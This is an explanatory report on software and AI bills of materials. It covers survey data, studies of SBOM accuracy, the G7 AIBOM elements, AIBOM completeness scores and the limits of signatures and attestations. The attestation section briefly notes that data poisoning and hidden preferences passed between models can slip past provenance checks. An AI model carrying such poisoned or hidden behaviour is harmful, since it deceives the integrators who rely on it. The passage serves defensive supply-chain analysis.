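ENISA surveyed organisations at the end of 2025 and received 334 responses. About 65% of the respondents had more than 250 employees, and more than 80% were companies that the Cyber Resilience Act directly affects. ENISA suggests that large organisations may be better able to prepare early for new laws. The results therefore probably overstate the average software company's progress.

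In the survey, 78% of respondents said their organisation had started adopting SBOMs: 44% reported a pilot or limited adoption, 25% broad adoption and 9% a mature, fully automated process.

Adoption can mean producing SBOMs, receiving them from suppliers or using them, and the results for these are very different.

| Activity | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Producing | 74% had partly or fully automated SBOM generation for each release; 10% did not generate SBOMs at all |
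| Receiving | 39% never received SBOMs with the off-the-shelf software they bought, 39% rarely did, and 2% always did |
| Using | 23% saw a significant gap between generating SBOMs and using them, 44% a moderate gap, and 7% no gap |

The SBOMs that suppliers did provide were often incomplete. While 24% of respondents needed full-depth SBOMs, which cover every layer of dependencies, only 14% received them. Another 27% needed that depth plus a statement of what the supplier didn't know, and 12% received it. Of ENISA's respondents, 45% said that a quarter or fewer of their suppliers met their organisation's requirements, and only 2% said that at least three quarters did.

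Only 10% of buyers had made SBOMs mandatory in their supplier contracts, and 37% included such requirements case by case. The Cyber Resilience Act may change this indirectly, because suppliers will have to write SBOMs anyway, and giving buyers a copy will take little extra effort.

Among respondents, 62% found it very or extremely difficult to make SBOMs highly complete. Matching components to known vulnerabilities was a serious barrier for 58%, as was the poor availability or quality of suppliers' SBOMs for 61%. According to ENISA, most respondents didn't know whether or how their own organisation used SBOMs. More respondents considered SBOMs a necessary defence (42%) than a mandatory burden (28%).

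ENISA's survey reports that 79% of organisations expect to be ready when the Act fully applies, but its other figures put only 57% safely ahead of the deadline. In those figures, 33% expected to be ready within a year and 24% needed six months more, while 30% needed two years or longer. ENISA also found that nearly a quarter of small companies and microenterprises had a mature process, compared with 6% of large companies. But these smaller firms made up only 16% of the sample, or about 53 organisations, so only roughly a dozen of them had a mature process. Some of that dozen may sell SBOM tools, which was the second most common way for microenterprises to be involved with SBOMs.

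Open-source projects have been slower. Nocera, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *On the adoption of software bill of materials in open-source software projects*, found that adoption was low but rising, and that only a limited fraction of the SBOMs contained the minimum or recommended information. Projects that publish SBOMs as a matter of policy seem to do better. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) judged their SBOMs to be of good quality, although 16% used a version of the SPDX format from May 2020. (SPDX and CycloneDX are the two most widely used formats.)

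### How accurate the lists are

Bhuiyan and colleagues used GitHub's tool to generate SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. No SBOM fully met the 2021 minimum, because all lacked the supplier's name. The SBOMs usually included component names, identifiers and relationships, as well as versions for direct dependencies. They listed indirect dependencies only when the tool knew the version of the package that needed them.

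Other tools also do badly on suppliers and licences. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that every tool it evaluated got these fields right less than 20% of the time. It attributes much of this to poor input, since the tools can only read what a project's developers wrote down, which is often inconsistent or incomplete.

Different tools can also produce very different results for the same software. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which nine scanning tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in one application. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes several causes. Some tools list packages that the project declares but never uses, or that developers need only for testing. Others fail to trace the dependencies of dependencies. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review,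 cites research showing that attackers might also manipulate an SBOM's contents by confusing the software that reads a project's files.

Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, argue that much of the inaccuracy comes from giving the tools the wrong input. Most earlier studies used the project file, where programmers list the packages they want. This file includes only direct dependencies and often gives a range of versions, such as any between 1.2.1 and 1.5.3. A lock file records the exact version that the installation software chose for every package, including indirect dependencies. Zhou and colleagues tested 2,414 open-source projects in four languages and found that the tools produced accurate and consistent SBOMs from lock files.

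Even an accurate SBOM did not lead to accurate alerts. Zhou and colleagues checked a set of scanner alerts by hand and found that 92.0% were false, mainly because a program often uses only part of a package. If the flaw is in a function that the program never calls, an attacker usually can't exploit it there, but the scanner checks only the package's name and version. Analysing which functions the program calls removed 61.9% of the false alerts. If that analysis removed no genuine alerts, a developer who started with 100 alerts would be left with 8 real ones and about 35 false ones.

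The software's producer can help by publishing a companion statement, in a format called VEX, on whether a known flaw affects its product. Zhou and colleagues point out that this only moves the work from the customer to the producer, who still has to investigate each alert.

CISA is more optimistic about accuracy. The 2021 document included a request that users tolerate mistakes because the practice was new. CISA dropped this request from the 2026 version on the grounds that, with better technology, "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". The studies give little support for that unless the producer worked from a lock file or something equally exact. CISA leaves methods for checking an SBOM's accuracy and completeness outside the document's scope, but suggests comparing the list with the source code or using tools that analyse the finished program.

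### Whether SBOMs speed up responses

The main argument for SBOMs is that they save time when somebody discovers a new flaw. CISA says that an organisation can check whether its SBOMs contain the vulnerable component, "significantly improving response time" compared with organisations that have none. This is plausible because searching a list is faster than inspecting every system. But CISA does not measure the improvement, and neither do the studies of accuracy, which test the lists and alerts rather than the people who act on them.

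The evidence from Log4Shell is only suggestive, because the organisations that responded best had other advantages too. In ENISA's survey, almost 37% of respondents thought SBOMs added quite a lot of value by reducing risk and avoiding costs, but this figure reflects opinion and does not measure how long anything took.

Researchers could settle the matter with an experiment in which they give several teams copies of the same systems, provide SBOMs to only half of the teams, announce a flaw, and time how long each team takes to find every affected system. They should also count the systems each team misses, because a team with an incomplete SBOM might finish faster but overlook some. CISA says that a recipient should be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect it if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. That conclusion would be unsafe if the tool that generated the SBOM left out indirect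 dependencies.

### What the G7 wants an AIBOM to contain

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published guidance on what an "SBOM for AI" should include (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The guidance describes 50 elements in seven groups. They are meant to be added to an ordinary SBOM, since an AI system also contains ordinary software.

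| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| The list itself | Author, version, format name, format version, author's signature, tool name, tool version, stage at which the author generated it, date and time, dependency relationships |
| The whole system | Name, components, producer, version, date and time, data flow, data usage, input and output properties, intended application area |
| Models | Name, identifier, version, date and time, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input and output properties, training properties, licence, external references |
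| Datasets | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationships, licence |
| Infrastructure | Software, hardware |
| Security | Controls, compliance, cybersecurity policy, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | Security metrics, operational performance |

The model's description should include its known limitations and its lineage, such as any models the developer fine-tuned or distilled to make it. A dataset's provenance covers where the data came from, how the developer collected, cleaned and labelled it, and how the developer generated any synthetic data. The sensitivity element covers whether a dataset contains personal data or copyrighted material.

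If the third party completed a full list in this form honestly, the benefits-advice firm would have answers to several of its questions: which base model the third party had used, whether another model had helped to write the welfare conversations, whether those conversations contained real claimants' details, and which licences applied. The firm could also use the hash to check that it had the right file.

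The guidance offers less on testing. The performance group covers security benchmarks and operational measures such as uptime and response speed, but no element covers the questions, settings and results of an ordinary accuracy test, or train-test overlap. A developer could include these in the linked documents, but could also complete every element without them. Entries can also be too general. The guidance gives "financial data" as one example of a dataset's content, and an equivalent entry such as "welfare conversations" would not show the firm which year's rules the conversations contained.

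The Working Group says that its guidance creates no requirements or standards, so the elements are voluntary. It also says that an SBOM for AI is not enough on its own to improve security and has to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. CISA's document, published two months later, mentions model cards and data cards as possible sources of useful information but adds no fields for AI.

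### What happens when a tool fills in the list

Software can generate an AIBOM from a model's Hugging Face page. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran a free generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, on every model with more than 100 downloads, and it worked for 97,940 of them. The tool collects the information already on the page, arranges it in the CycloneDX format and scores its completeness out of 100.

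The mean score was 54.31, and even the best models reached only 68.7. To interpret these numbers, it helps to know how the generator calculates them. It divides the fields into five categories, each worth a certain number of points, and awards points in proportion to the share of fields it has filled:

category score = (fields present / total fields) × category weight

It then adds up the categories and deducts a percentage if important fields are missing.

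| Category | Maximum points | Average share of points earned | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| Links to outside material | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The averages add up to about 57, and deductions bring this down to 54.31. An integrator learns nothing about the model's quality or history from the required fields, which are worth 20 points. These fields include the name and version of the list's format and a serial number, which the generator supplies. Every model got full marks for them, and no model scored below 46.6. A score of 54 is therefore much closer to the bottom of the real range than it looks, and doesn't mean that an integrator has half of what it needs.

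The results for individual fields are more informative.

| Field | AIBOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use, information about training, or test metrics | 0% |

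Almost every AIBOM had its description field filled in, but only 211 contained anything other than placeholder text. If Erfan and colleagues had checked only whether the field was filled, they would have reported near-perfect coverage. None of the fields in their results covers a model's ancestry, so a developer could have omitted the base model without losing any points.

Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. Intended use is a standard part of a model card, so it is unlikely that none of the 97,940 model pages included it. Test metrics also scored 0%, although Chakraborti and colleagues found that some developers on Hugging Face do document their evaluations. Most likely, the tool didn't recognise this information or copy it into the right field. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's methods may affect which fields appear. Their figures therefore reflect both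 the pages and the tool, and a developer with a thorough model card could still get a poor AIBOM.

The score also doesn't measure whether an entry is true or useful. A developer who typed "various web sources" into the dataset field would presumably get the same credit as one who named every source. The 269 models with the top score included many repackaged copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, usually compressed to run on ordinary computers. People who make such copies can reuse much of the original documentation, which may not describe the effects of compression.

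The benefits-advice firm's model would probably resemble the worst-documented group, the 18,667 models with no licence, no named dataset and no link to a paper. Only 2.87% of these had an entry for technical limitations, and 1.33% had one for a safety risk assessment. The rates may be even lower for small fine-tunes, because Erfan and colleagues left out the roughly 97% of models on the site that didn't meet their download threshold or didn't yield a usable result.

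### Offering AIBOMs to developers

If a tool can write an AIBOM in seconds, developers might accept one that somebody else has prepared. Nocera, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are AIBOMs Welcome?* by sending 278 pull requests, each containing a finished AIBOM, to popular repositories on Hugging Face. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's files, which the owner can accept, reject or ignore.

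In a preliminary study, Nocera and colleagues found that few repository owners accepted proposals to adopt bills of materials. Individual users were more likely to accept than organisations. Few people engaged with the proposals, and those who did had mixed opinions. The study concludes that adoption may start with individuals and spread to organisations.

Several things could explain the low acceptance. Some owners may never have seen the request. Organisations may need a lawyer or manager to approve a statement about data and licences, especially one that an outsider drafted. Others may have been wary of files from strangers, which is sensible after the attack on XZ Utils. A developer who had already written a model card might reasonably see little point in a second file with the same information.

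The experiment therefore shows that a free file isn't enough to persuade most developers, but it doesn't show that they would refuse if customers asked. In ENISA's survey, 43% of respondents said the Cyber Resilience Act had significantly accelerated their investment in SBOM tools. No law yet puts similar pressure on a small developer to publish an AIBOM. A useful follow-up would be to send the same request from a large customer and compare acceptance rates.

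Such lists would also have limited value to an integrator, even if every owner accepted them. D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) built a similar generator, ALOHA. Erfan and colleagues note that ALOHA also reads the model card, and that its makers reported problems with incomplete and inconsistent cards when they tried it on 312 models.

### What signatures and attestations can establish

An AIBOM can be complete but false. *AIBoMGen* (2026) makes the same point about model cards, calling them "self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence" without cryptographic checking or outside oversight. Signatures and attestations can make parts of a record checkable.

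To sign a file, a developer's software calculates the file's hash and combines it with a private key, a secret number that only the developer has. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits both the file and the key, and the check fails if someone has changed the file. The person checking must get the public key from a source they trust, because an impostor could publish a fake model with a signature and key that match it.

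A signature on an AIBOM lets the firm check who made its claims and that nobody has changed them since. CISA describes its new signature field in the same limited way and treats the accuracy of the contents separately. If the third party signs the statement "we removed all personal data", the firm knows who made the claim and would have better evidence in a dispute, but it doesn't know whether the third party removed the data. A signature also doesn't show that a model is safe, just as Jia Tan's genuine signature on the XZ archives didn't show that they were free of tampering.

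An attestation goes further, because it does for a model what a build record does for a software package. For the welfare model, it might read as follows:

- Output: a weights file with hash 9f2c…
- Starting point: a base model with hash 07de…
- Training data: a dataset with hash c3e8…
- Program: training software with hash 51ab…

The firm can check some of this itself by hashing its download and comparing the result with the first line, then comparing the second line with the hash of the original developer's base model. If both match and the firm trusts whoever signed the attestation, it has good evidence of the model's direct ancestor without running a statistical test on the weights.

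The attestation's reliability depends on who or what observed the training. If the third party writes it by hand afterwards, it can put any hash in the third line. Erfan and colleagues describe several systems that try to prevent this. AIBoMGen creates and signs the AIBOM during training, so the record comes from the training system instead of someone's memory. Atlas, Laminator and AICert add special hardware. One kind, a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and can sign a statement of which program it ran. A developer would have to defeat the hardware to forge such a statement, which is much harder than editing a text file.

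Even a perfect attestation leaves many safety questions unanswered. The dataset's hash identifies a file but doesn't reveal its contents. If someone had slipped 250 poisoned documents into the conversations, the attestation would correctly identify the poisoned dataset, the training would run as described, and every check would pass. The checks would also pass for a student model that picked up a hidden preference from lists of numbers. TanStack's malicious packages had valid build records for a similar reason.

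The dataset's hash is much more useful if someone trustworthy can see the data. Suppose the third party won't publish its conversations but will show them to an auditor in confidence. The auditor can hash the data it receives. If the result matches the dataset's hash, c3e8…, these are the conversations the third party used, not a cleaned-up set prepared for the visit. The auditor can then search them for national insurance numbers or repealed benefit rules and publish a signed report. The firm could learn from such a report that a particular handbook was not in the fine-tuning data, which it could never establish from the weights.

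The audit would cover only the data that the attestation names. It could extend to pretraining only if the base model's developer had kept a similar record. Otherwise, the evidence would go back no further than the base model's hash.

### Why nobody can fill the gaps afterwards

Researchers have partly solved the problem of inaccurate SBOMs by using lock files. A lock file is reliable because the package manager writes it when it chooses the packages. Tools that infer those choices later from a project file often get them wrong. For models, the closest equivalent to a lock file is a log that the training system writes as it runs. A tool that generates an AI bill of materials from a finished model card has the same weakness as one that reads a project file, and it often has less information to work from.

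If a supplier provides no SBOM for ordinary software, an analyst can still identify many of its components by examining the finished program, because a package's code usually stays in one piece and keeps distinctive names or patterns. An analyst cannot identify a model's training data this way, because the data leaves no such separate pieces in the weights.

What a tool can put in an AIBOM therefore depends on where the information exists.

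| Information about the welfare model | What a tool can do with the published folder |
|---|---|
| File hashes, architecture, vocabulary size | Calculate it or read it from the files |
| Licence, named datasets, named base model | Copy it, if the developer wrote it down |
| Unnamed data sources, filtering, models that wrote or rated the training text, unpublished test results | Nothing |

Existing tools sometimes omit even the information in the first row. Only 59% of the AIBOMs that Erfan and colleagues generated included the model's vocabulary size, although a language model's configuration file normally contains it. Better software could fix many of these omissions. It could also compare weights to add a likely base model, as long as it labelled the result as an estimate.

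No software can solve the problem in the last row, because a list generated from a published repository can't include information the developer never recorded. Converting the third party's few lines of text into a valid CycloneDX file would make them easier for a scanner to read, but the firm would know no more about the welfare conversations. The firm might be worse off if a manager saw a long, official-looking file and assumed that somebody had checked the model.

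CISA's rule about missing information would help here, because an empty field could mean that the third party doesn't know the answer, that it is withholding it, or that the generator failed to find it. If the field read "unknown: we bought these conversations from a contractor", the firm would know to ask who the contractor was. If it read "withheld", the firm could offer to sign a confidentiality agreement. The third party could write either note in a minute while the people who trained the model still remember what they did.
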